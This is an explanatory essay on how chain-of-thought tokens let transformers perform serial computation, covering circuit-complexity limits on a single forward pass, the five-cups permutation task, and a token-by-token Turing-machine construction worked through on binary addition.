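# Chain of thought as a general serial computer for transformers

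## How a transformer computes, and what intermediate tokens add

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in a text and produces the next token (a word or a piece of a word), then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Chain of thought (CoT) consists of the intermediate tokens that the model generates between the question and its answer. A transformer can do only a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token, but chain of thought gets around this limit by spreading the computation over many tokens, each of which becomes input for the next.

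The practice came before most of the theory. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" for tasks such as long addition and executing short programs. A year later Jason Wei and colleagues found that large models would write out their steps without special training if the prompt included a few worked examples. The name "chain of thought" comes from their paper. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct final answers, and the models came to write chains of many thousands of tokens. The content and training differ considerably across these three stages, but the mechanism is the same.

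### One forward pass

A forward pass runs the input through all the model's layers once and produces one next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this computation for readers from logic and complexity theory roughly as follows.

Each token first becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position in the text. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For every position i, the layer computes a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The score between positions i and j is the dot product q(i)·k(j), scaled by a constant. Softmax exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Position i then receives the weighted sum of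 the values. The second part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already at that position.

Language models also apply a mask: position i gets weight zero on every position after it, so information flows only from earlier text to later text. At the end, the vector at the last position determines the next token. (Strictly, it determines a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples from those. Taking the most probable token each time makes the whole thing deterministic, which is simpler to reason about.)

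A layer can process all positions at once, whether there are ten or a hundred thousand. The layers must run in order because each uses the output of the one below. So a forward pass is very wide and not very deep, and a longer input makes it wider without adding layers.

Width helps with only some kinds of work. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but many of them can happen at once. 512 processors can add pairs, 256 can add the results, and so on, until the total is ready after ten rounds. Serial computation is work in which each step needs the result of the step before, so adding processors does not shorten it. The usual measure is circuit depth, which is the longest path from an input to an output when the computation is drawn as a network of simple gates. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point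 out that with one processor for every gate, the time a computation takes is proportional to this depth. The depth of the shallowest possible circuit therefore measures the serial work that parallel hardware cannot remove.

### The decoding loop

Call the forward pass f. It maps a text to one token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the generation of k tokens from a prompt x as

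f^0(x) = x

f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

where the dot means "append". After zero steps there is only the prompt. Each further step runs f on everything so far and sticks the resulting token on the end. The name for this is autoregressive decoding. The function f stays the same throughout: the weights do not change between steps, and anything that differs from one step to the next has to come from the text. This fixed mapping from the text so far to the next token is the step function.

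Appending a token adds power, even though the model had already computed everything that went into choosing it, because the token carries information from the last layer back to the first. Information otherwise moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The vector at position i after layer 30 depends only on the vectors at positions 1 to i after layer 29. A result that first exists after layer 30 can therefore reach layer 31, at the same position or a later one, but never layer 5. Serving software keeps the vectors of earlier positions in memory to save recomputing them, but layer 5 at a new position still receives only what layer 4 produced at those earlier positions.

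The last layer's output determines the next written token, which enters the first layer as ordinary input on the following pass. In a standard transformer, this is the only route from later layers to earlier ones, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this loop as a way of propagating state forward. Merrill and Sabharwal compare each intermediate token to the recurrent state of older networks, which carried a memory from one word to the next.

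An intermediate token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector the model computes it from holds thousands of numbers. A result that takes more than about 17 bits to write down therefore needs more than one token.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone repeatedly swaps the cups at two places, and the task is to report the final arrangement. The result depends on the order of the swaps. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the cups at places 1 and 3 and then those at places 3 and 5 gives CBEDA, while making the same swaps in reverse order gives EBADC.

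With chain of thought, the model writes the order after each swap:

| Step | Places swapped | Order written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A E B D C |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | A E D B C |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | A C D B E |

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) uses a formal version of this task, in which each of the 120 possible orders is a single token. With that encoding, f^1(x) is the prompt followed by CBADE, f^2(x) is the prompt followed by CBADE and CBEDA, and f^6(x) ends in the answer. Each pass finds the last order written and the next swap in the list, then applies that one swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand passes.

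Without chain of thought, the model has to get from the list of swaps to ACDBE in a single pass. If each layer applied one swap, the model could handle only as many swaps as it has layers. It can handle more by merging swaps in parallel, because rearrangements combine like the additions above. Swaps 1 and 2 together turn ABCDE into CBEDA, swaps 3 and 4 turn it into ECBDA, and swaps 5 and 6 turn it into AEDCB. One layer can work out all three at once, since none of them depends on the others. A second round merges the first two into a single rearrangement, which turns ABCDE into AEBDC, and a third round merges in the last one to reach ACDBE. Six swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. According to *T^2MLR* (2026), this kind of parallel scan, whose number of layers is the base-2 logarithm of the number of swaps, is the shallowest learnable solution known for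 transformers.

The number of layers the scan needs grows slowly, with the logarithm of the list's length, but a given model has a fixed number of layers, so some lists of swaps are too long for it to scan. With fewer than five cups, a cleverer method can handle lists of every length with the same number of layers. For two cups, it is enough to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd or even. The order of the swaps doesn't matter, and a wide, shallow computation counts well. The rearrangements of three or four cups also break down into a few stages of such counting (in technical terms, the group of permutations is solvable). The rearrangements of five cups don't, which is why researchers keep choosing five.

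### Four complexity classes

Whether a shallow method for five cups exists is a question about complexity classes, which are sets of problems that need similar resources. Four matter here. "Polynomial" means growing like n² or n³ with the input length n, rather than like 2ⁿ.

| Class | Problems solvable by | Sample problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs | Did more than half of n voters vote yes? |
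| NC1 | polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, with depth that grows like the logarithm of n | What is the order of five cups after n swaps? |
| L | a program whose working memory grows only like the logarithm of n, enough to hold a few positions in the input | Every room has one exit, marked with the number of the room it leads to. Does room 1 lead eventually to room n? |
| P | a program that takes a polynomial number of steps | Given some facts and a list of if-then rules, does a certain further fact follow? |

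Each class contains the ones above it. The sample problems are also "complete" for their classes, meaning they are among the hardest problems in them. For example, a constant-depth circuit for the cups problem could be used to build one for any problem in NC1. David Barrington proved this in 1989 for arbitrary rearrangements of five items. The version with swaps is just as hard, because four swaps are enough to produce any such rearrangement.

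These classes are useful here because a transformer's layers behave like the layers of a circuit. Under assumptions about numerical precision and the form of attention, the theorems show that transformers without chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0, and that transformers with a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

Nobody has proved that the four classes differ. A nearby separation has been proved: AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates, is strictly smaller than TC0, because constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute a majority vote without those gates. No comparable separation is known above TC0, so TC0 might equal NC1. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their August 2026 survey that it is open whether TC0 equals P. If it did, all the classes in the table would be the same, though hardly anyone in the field expects that.

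The AI-generated proofs of late 2026 have not settled the matter either. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post of 3 December 2026 on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that there are still no good approaches to the more famous question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Anthropic had proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November, but Fortnow explains in his post on that result, on the same blog, that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

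So the claim that no transformer can track five cups in one pass, over lists of every length, is conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1. It is a safe bet and not a theorem. The bare conjecture is also a statement about worst cases, which leaves room for a shallow model to get most lists right and fail on a few nasty ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) closes much of that gap. It starts from a somewhat stronger assumption, that shallow circuits fail on some input at every sufficiently large length, and derives a cap on how often any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can be right on average. (The proof concerns the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce.)

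### What weights could do, what training finds, what a model does

Results like these are about expressivity, meaning what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. Learnability is about whether training on a feasible amount of data does find it. Neither expressivity nor learnability theorems establish how a particular trained model behaves on the inputs people give it.

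A proof that no weights can solve a task also applies to trained models, but a proof that some weights can solve it doesn't show that training will find them. The table of cup orders above shows that a simple step function is enough, and a transformer can express it. Yet *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) found that, when the steps were written out, the five-object task was harder to train than two simpler ones (working out whether a count is odd or even, and evaluating logical formulas). Results varied more with the random starting point, and accuracy held up less well on longer inputs. On long sequences, the models had trouble retrieving the right marker or object name from the text, so the difficulty was in finding the next swap rather than carrying it out. The paper's tentative explanation is that each step takes more tokens in this task,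 which makes training noisier. Accuracy was still rising during training, so the models may have needed to train for longer. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) also reports a clear gap between what state-space models, a rival architecture, can express and what they learn on groups of rearrangements in which order matters.

The impossibility results concern inputs of unbounded length, so they may not explain a real model's errors on short inputs. A model with 40 layers that performed one round of merging per layer could in principle handle 2^40 swaps, about a trillion. If such a model loses track of the cups after thirty swaps in one pass, the reason is that training found a weaker method, not that the model is limited to TC0. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the five-item task because of its theoretical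 hardness, but states that the asymptotic bound does not establish the cause of errors on finite tests.

Models can also succeed without doing the serial work. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues that a transformer can often turn a tracking problem into a retrieval problem, because the whole input stays available to attention. If a story about the cups mentions halfway through that cup B is at place 4, and nobody touches place 4 afterwards, the model can look up that sentence and skip every swap before it. Ordinary text contains many such reminders, but a bare list of swaps has none. A chain of thought adds them by recording the order after each swap.

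## The claim that a general algorithm could be a procedure over tokens

The rule behind the table of cup orders is tiny. It applies one swap to the last order written, and it works on a list of any length, but only for moving cups. A bolder hypothesis is that large language models learn a similar rule that applies far more widely. On this view, much of a model's ability to solve hard problems comes from one learned procedure that it carries out in its chain of thought, and this procedure is the same in every subject, whether mathematics, programming or law. The text holds the intermediate results and the model's place in the work, and the weights that implement the procedure take up little room compared with those that store facts. A token-level procedure is a learned way of working that keeps its state and its control flow (whatever decides which step comes next) in the generated text.

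### Rules in the weights, working in the text

A procedure over tokens still depends on the weights, because the weights compute every token. Long addition works similarly, with a person's memory in place of the weights and paper in place of the tokens. Someone who adds 347 and 285 on paper remembers the sums of single digits and a rule for working from right to left, writing the last digit of each sum and carrying the rest. First, 7 and 5 make 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. Then 4, 8 and the carried 1 make 13, so they write 3 and carry 1. Finally, 3, 2 and the carried 1 make 6, and the answer is 632. The person remembers the facts and the rule but carries out the steps on paper, and the same small rule works for numbers with fifty digits.

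A model follows "a procedure over tokens" when its weights hold enough to take one good step and it solves the problem by repeating such steps. At the opposite extreme, a model has in effect stored the answer, or a circuit for exactly that type of problem, and writes out intermediate steps it doesn't need.

Sometimes the text holds part of the rule too. A model may write that it will try small cases first and look for a pattern, and then follow that plan for the next thousand tokens. The weights then need to supply only the ability to follow a plan and the tendency to write sensible ones.

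### Architecture, interpreter, policy

People who call language models "general" may mean the architecture, the step function or the way the model chooses its steps, and these are very different claims.

The architecture is general if the decoding loop can run any algorithm, given the right weights or prompt. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, argue that even untrained models have this property, and that training adds "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the computation someone wants. If so, this generality can't explain why a trained model writes proofs and an untrained one writes noise. Lewandowski and colleagues also attribute models' reported failures at planning and logic to prompts that did not elicit the right computation. Because generality in this sense is compatible with any failure,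 it is not much help in predicting what a model will do.

An interpreter is a step function that carries out whatever instructions it finds in the text, as a laptop's processor does with a program. In principle, it can be very small. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* explains that once a machine reaches a certain limited complexity, harder tasks require only more storage. Lewandowski and colleagues build on a universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, whose rule table has at most 30 entries. A machine that small is very slow, though, and somebody has to write its program.

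A policy chooses the next step, such as splitting the problem, trying something, checking it or going back. Suppose one problem is to find a whole number from 1 to 16 that gives 156 when added to its square, and another is to find which of 16 successive versions of a program introduced a bug. In the first, trying 8 gives 72, which is too small, so 9 to 16 remain. Trying 12 gives 156. In the second, version 8 works, so the bug arrived somewhere in 9 to 16. Version 12 fails, so it arrived in 9 to 12, and so on. Both chains record the range still open, test near the middle and discard half. They differ only in the knowledge they use, which is how to square a number in the first and how to run a program in the second.

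According to the hypothesis, the same learned machinery produces both chains. But a model could also have learned halving separately from mathematics texts and from programming forums, and the chains would look just as similar, so reading them can't show which happened.

### Turing's clerk

Before electronic computers existed, Turing (1936) set out to define what a mechanical method can calculate by analysing how a human clerk computes, in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The clerk writes on a paper tape divided into squares, sees at most a fixed number of symbols at a time, and has a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols he sees and his state of mind determine his next move. Turing adds that the clerk can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the tape.

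Turing then gets rid of the states of mind. The clerk can stop after any step and forget the work, provided he leaves a note of instructions that lets him do one more step and write the next note. The tape and the note are then the complete state of the computation. The decoding loop works similarly, since only the text changes between steps. Lewandowski and colleagues compare a person following a book of instructions on paper with a processor running a program in memory and a language model following a prompt.

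The parallel is inexact in several ways. Attention can reach the whole text at every step, while the clerk sees only a few squares, so producing one token may involve far more work than one of his moves. The clerk can erase a symbol, but a model can only append and must work out which of its notes is current. The clerk also acts on what his note means, whereas a model's tokens can affect the next one in ways unrelated to their ordinary meaning. Most importantly, the clerk already has a method. Turing was defining what a method is and didn't need to explain how anyone finds one, but a model with an unfamiliar problem has to choose its own steps. The model has also memorized a great deal of text, which may let it skip those steps.

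Beren Millidge's *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023) updates the analogy by treating the language model as the processor, the prompt and context as the working memory, and techniques such as chain of thought and self-correction as the first instructions of an assembly language. Millidge acknowledges that a processor's instruction has one correct result, while "summarize this text" has many, and the same model may do it well on one run and badly on the next. Millidge also acknowledges that nobody knows a minimal set of language operations from which all the others could be built, as engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates. But a model will attempt almost anything a person can describe, whereas a processor has a fixed list of instructions. Millidge mainly discusses ordinary software that calls a model many times, so much of the control flow is in that software.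 The token-level hypothesis demands more of the model, which has to supply the control flow itself.

### Many skills strung together

Erik Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* contrasts this computer-like view with the common view of language models as databases of compressed knowledge. The serious alternative to a general procedure is a richer version of the database view, in which the model has learned many separate skills, each tied to certain subjects or types of problem, and chain of thought only strings them together.

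*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 forum post, hypothesizes that all a model has, and all it needs, is a large enough bag of heuristics, meaning simple, local functions learned from training data, such as lookups. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) found something like this inside language models doing basic arithmetic. A sparse set of neurons explained most of the behaviour, each responding to a pattern in the input numbers and promoting the answers that match it. This is good evidence against a neat addition algorithm inside the network. It is weaker evidence against procedures that run over many tokens, since a person who knows the single-digit sums by rote can still follow a general rule for long addition.

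Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the intermediate tokens fill the context with material that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. He thinks that most of the time models probably don't learn the algorithm. This would help explain why they have improved so steadily in mathematics and programming, where training can reward answers that a machine can check.

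Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine the opposite. He pointed to the chain of thought behind the company's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and said the model reasons as a human would, without a proof checker. No training text contained the solution, so the model can't have retrieved it whole, but it may have combined many stored mathematical skills in a new way. The published chain is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so outsiders can't examine the original steps.

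The way laboratories train models also seems to fit the many-skills picture better. Andrew Ng's *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes researchers laboriously preparing data for a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, and building simulated environments in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser. If one procedure served every subject, less of this work should be necessary. But even someone with an excellent general method has to learn how a website behaves, so this training is evidence against a shared procedure only where it teaches ways of working rather than facts.

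### Five premises and their tests

The case for the hypothesis rests on five premises, and a different observation would test each.

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass does limited serial work | Without chain of thought, accuracy falls as the number of dependent steps grows | One fixed model tracks five cups in a single pass over lists of every length |
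| Written tokens lift the limit | Altering an intermediate result alters the answer to match | Meaningless filler works as well as real steps on serial tasks |
| Training can find useful procedures | A model trained on short problems stays correct on much longer ones | Accuracy collapses just past the training length |
| The same procedure serves different subjects | Practice in one subject improves work in unrelated ones | Every subject needs its own practice, even when the prompt supplies the facts |
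| The procedure is compact compared with stored knowledge | A small model that can look up facts reasons as well as a large one | Removing the knowledge also removes the reasoning |

Theorems help support the premises about single passes and written tokens. The other three premises depend on training, and each can fail separately. A model might learn a sound but separate procedure for each subject. Or it might learn a shared procedure so mixed with its knowledge that storing it takes a trillion weights.

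Failure on a long problem is weak evidence that a model lacks a general procedure. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), the forum writer eggsyntax relays an argument about error rates from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes fifteen steps without an error only about 46 percent of the time. The pattern of failures is more informative. If the model has a sound procedure but unreliable steps, its accuracy should decline steadily as problems get longer, and more slowly if it checks its work. If its skills are tied to familiar material, it should also fail on short problems that look unfamiliar.

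One experiment in the post comes close to that test. It uses blocks world, a classic planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of coloured blocks. Models in mid-2024 did rather badly at it, and when researchers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones, even the largest models' scores dropped to almost zero. The necessary steps hadn't changed, so the drop looked like evidence against any general procedure. It also fit the view of François Chollet, who devised the ARC visual puzzles, that models only match problems against the vast number they have seen. But the replacement words made for unnatural English (one object could "feast" another, for instance), and eggsyntax thought people would also find the fully scrambled versions nearly incomprehensible.

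A few months later OpenAI's o1-preview, which uses long chains of thought, did much better on both the plain and the disguised problems, and eggsyntax became significantly more inclined to think that language models can reason generally. In a later overview of his posts, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, he saw no fundamental architectural limit that would stop them from reaching human-level generality. The o1-preview result fits the token-level hypothesis well. His broader conclusion fits that hypothesis too, but it also fits the view that models have a large collection of skills, because a large enough collection might cover most of what people do.

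### How small could the core be?

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made the best-known case for compactness in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He said that training on internet text does two unrelated things, filling a network with knowledge and making it intelligent by building small circuits and algorithms. He would like to remove most of the knowledge, leaving a "cognitive core". He suspects that memory gets in the way, since people are bad at memorizing and so have to look for general patterns. He guesses that the core would have about a billion parameters (adjustable weights). Patel thought it might be far smaller, and noted that a recent 20-billion-parameter model was much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion.

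Karpathy conceded that a compact core needs some basic knowledge, because a model that looks up everything can't think in its head. The circuits he describes are inside the network, and he doesn't say that they have to work through written tokens, so a compact core could exist even if the token-level hypothesis were false.

The two ideas are compatible, because a small model might make up for simple steps by taking more of them. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) quotes a commenter who expects extra steps to make up for a lot, perhaps enough for a model with a relatively weak forward pass to be a roughly human-level AI safety researcher. He expects this partly because he can imagine excellent human researchers who do nearly all their conscious thinking as inner speech.

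Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated so cleanly from knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and generalize it only after much practice, so removing the examples may remove the technique. Good reasoning may also need broad abstractions that small models can't fit. He cites interpretability research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". Small models have improved. By Goedecke's figures, a 3-billion-parameter model scores about 65 percent on the MMLU benchmark, against about 44 percent for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But MMLU tests general knowledge as well as reasoning, so the gain doesn't show that anyone has separated the two.

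### The link to Soares's argument

A compact procedure shared across subjects would support one premise of an influential argument about AI risk. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that at some point an AI's capabilities will generalize far beyond its training while its alignment (its pursuit of the goals its developers intended) will not. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, so training tends to converge on them. What the system optimizes for remains a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls it toward the developers' goals. A procedure of breaking problems down, trying solutions and checking them fits this description, since it works equally well for almost any goal. If capability is instead a collection of subject-specific skills,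 each new field needs its own training, and developers get more chances to notice and correct bad behaviour along the way. But a shared procedure wouldn't establish Soares's conclusion. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the sudden rise of humans to a bottleneck peculiar to evolution, the difficulty of passing knowledge between generations, and sees no reason to expect equally sharp jumps in AI. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) sets out the case that good motives might generalize as widely as capabilities, since an AI that is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful can let that motive guide it in many different situations. Pessimists question whether training has really produced that motive.

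## What proofs say a transformer can compute with and without intermediate steps

Two of those five premises, that one pass does limited serial work and that written tokens lift the limit, can be proved without training a model. The proofs concern expressivity, or what a transformer can compute, and they assume an idealized transformer with exact rules for its attention and arithmetic. The results depend a good deal on the idealization, especially on how many bits each number has.

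### One pass as a shallow circuit

Theorists show that one pass stays within TC0 by translating the transformer into a circuit. As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the argument, theorists build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and then connect the circuits of successive layers. The depth of each piece does not depend on the input length n, and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has constant depth. Its size grows only polynomially, since attention compares at most n² pairs of positions. Most pieces need only AND, OR and NOT gates, but the weighted average in attention sums as many as n numbers and so needs majority gates.

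This translation assumes "log precision", where the number of bits in each number grows in proportion to log n. For a million tokens, log n is about 20, and 20 bits are enough to record a position in the text or count the tokens. Real hardware has a fixed number of bits, however long the input gets. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with constant precision can solve only problems in AC0, the class without majority gates. Rounding causes this limit. Someone who counts by ones and keeps only three significant digits gets stuck at 1,000, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000.

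At constant precision, one pass can't track five cups over lists of every length, and the proof doesn't rely on a conjecture. One pass can't track two cups either, because telling odd from even is also outside AC0, so the result has as much to do with counting as with serial work. At log precision the model can count, and the claim about five cups again depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems for which the limit on one pass also depends on a conjecture, each with its own. They include solving systems of linear equations and finding whether a network of one-way links leads from one point to another.

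Theorists have few tools for proving such conjectures. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the main techniques behind the AC0 results cannot establish comparable limits for TC0. AI may change this. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, posted on 25 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication (the power of n in the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices) is exactly 9/4. He writes that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow's view a week later was much less hopeful. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave the question about the five cups open, since P could differ from NP and still equal TC0. None of the results Aaronson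 lists separates TC0 from NC1.

The limit also assumes that the number of layers stays fixed. If a model gains a few layers each time the input doubles in length, it can run the parallel scan described earlier on lists of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal studied this possibility in a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove a version for finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and read the input once, symbol by symbol. The five cups make an automaton with 120 states. For any automaton and any maximum length, they construct a transformer that gives the right answer in one pass, with one attention head per layer and a depth proportional to the logarithm of that length.

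Letting a transformer's depth grow logarithmically with input length removes only part of the limit. The model is still a fast parallel computer, and most theorists believe that the hardest problems in P, such as deriving a fact from a list of if-then rules, have no fast parallel solution.

### A Turing machine written out in tokens

A Turing machine is the formal version of Turing's clerk, with a head that sits on one square of the tape. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves. Turing machines can run any algorithm, so a transformer that can simulate every Turing machine can too.

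Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published the first proof of this kind in 2019, and a full version, *Attention is Turing complete*, in 2021. Unlike a modern language model, their transformer has a separate network for reading the input, a non-standard form of attention, unlimited precision, and position vectors that contain the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i². They did not mention chain of thought, but Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the transformer outputs the changes to the machine's configuration as well as the answer, which amounts to chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses neither the separate network nor the special position vectors, and needs only log precision.

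The main difficulty is the tape, which can grow without limit while the model's vectors stay the same size. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer never writes the tape out. Each token records a single change, consisting of the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the move it makes. To produce the next token, the model works out everything it needs from this record of changes:

1. It finds the head. Attention spreads evenly over the tokens written so far and collects their moves, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. The result is the average move, which is the head's displacement from its starting square divided by the number of tokens.
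2. It reads the square under the head. Attention looks for the latest token that wrote on that square. If there is none, the model takes the symbol from the input, or a blank if the head is beyond the input.
3. It applies the rule. The feed-forward network looks up the current state and symbol in the rule table and produces the next token.

One token therefore covers one step of the machine. Once the machine halts, the model copies out the answer, one token per symbol.

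### Exact lookup from averages

The second of these operations is difficult because attention computes averages, not sums. A displacement of 2 squares appears as 2/2 after two moves and as 2/6 after six, and the model has to map both values to the same square.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, an ordinary transformer component that rescales vectors. In their definition, it subtracts the mean from every entry and then divides the vector by its length. Their "layer-norm hash" is

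φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

The four entries add up to zero, so their mean is zero and only the division by the length has any effect. Multiplying x and y by the same positive number therefore does not change φ, so φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1) for every i. For example, φ(2/2, 1/2) and φ(2/6, 1/6) both equal φ(2, 1).

Attention can then compare two displacements q and k through the dot product of their hashes:

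φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This is 1 when q = k and less than 1 otherwise, because the square of the denominator exceeds the square of the numerator by (q − k)². An attention head that takes only the highest score will therefore find an exact match whenever one exists. The score also includes a small bonus for later tokens, so if the machine has written on a square several times, the head picks the latest symbol.

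### Adding one to eleven

For example, one machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts on the leftmost digit in a state called "seek", in which it moves right without changing the digits. When it reaches a blank, it turns back and enters the state "carry". In that state it moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1 before halting. Its table has six rules.

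Given 1011, which is eleven, the transformer writes these tokens:

| Step | Head on square | Symbol there | Where the model finds it | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | input | seek, 0, right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 5 | 5 | blank | beyond the input | carry, blank, left |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | token 4 | carry, 0, left |
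| 7 | 3 | 1 | token 3 | carry, 0, left |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | token 2 | halt, 1, stay |

Four more tokens copy out 1100, which is twelve. (Merrill and Sabharwal's version keeps the input, the working and the output on separate tapes. A single tape makes the example shorter.)

At step 7, the six earlier tokens contain four moves to the right and two to the left, so the average move is 2/6. The hash turns this into φ(2, 1), which stands for two squares to the right of the start. Attention compares it with the hashes for the squares on which tokens 1 to 6 wrote, and the scores are 0.447, 0.949, 1, 0.990, 0.976 and 0.990. Token 3 scores highest, and it wrote a 1. Token 6 gives the machine's current state, "carry". The rule for "carry" and 1 is to write 0 and move left, which becomes token 7.

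If the machine went back to "seek" to add another 1, it would soon reach square 3 again. Tokens 3 and 7 both record writes to that square, so both would score 1, and the bonus for later tokens would select token 7 and its 0.

The weights in this construction hold the six rules and the lookup machinery. They stay the same whether the number has four digits or four thousand, and only the chain gets longer. The construction also works for more complex machines, including a universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out. Applying the construction to a universal machine gives a single transformer that can run any program in its prompt, within the idealization's limits on precision. So the proof shows that some setting of the weights makes a transformer a general interpreter, but it doesn't show whether any model has a good policy.

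### What each length of chain buys

Merrill and Sabharwal summarize the power of chain of thought in terms of three resources. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with about s squares of tape, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve with about t intermediate tokens. In each case t may depend on the input length n. They prove that

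TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ soft-TIME(t² + n²)

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and "soft" means ignoring logarithmic factors.

The simulation above proves the first inclusion. The other two follow from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. For the space bound, the machine stores only the t tokens and computes each new one in a small workspace that it reuses. For the time bound, it runs n + t forward passes, each comparing the current position with at most n + t others, for a total of roughly (n + t)² operations.

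The time bounds leave a gap between t and t² because a transformer can read the whole text in one pass, whereas a Turing machine reads only one square of each tape per step. A transformer might therefore need far fewer tokens than a Turing machine needs steps.

| Length of the chain | What the model can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| about log n | nothing beyond TC0 | the five cups, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
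| about n | run any finite automaton, including the five cups, and any linear-time Turing machine | problems that need much more than n² time, or much more than n memory |
| about n² | find out whether one-way links lead from one point to another | problems that need much more than n⁴ time |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P | everything outside P |
| no limit | anything a Turing machine can compute | problems that no algorithm solves |

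Merrill and Sabharwal bounded transformers with logarithmic chains by the class L, but Kolaitis and Sengupta give the tighter bound of TC0. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many chains of length log n, so a shallow circuit can try them all at once, check every token in each, and keep the one the model would have written. In the complexity-theoretic sense, then, about twenty tokens of working on a million-token input add no serial computation.

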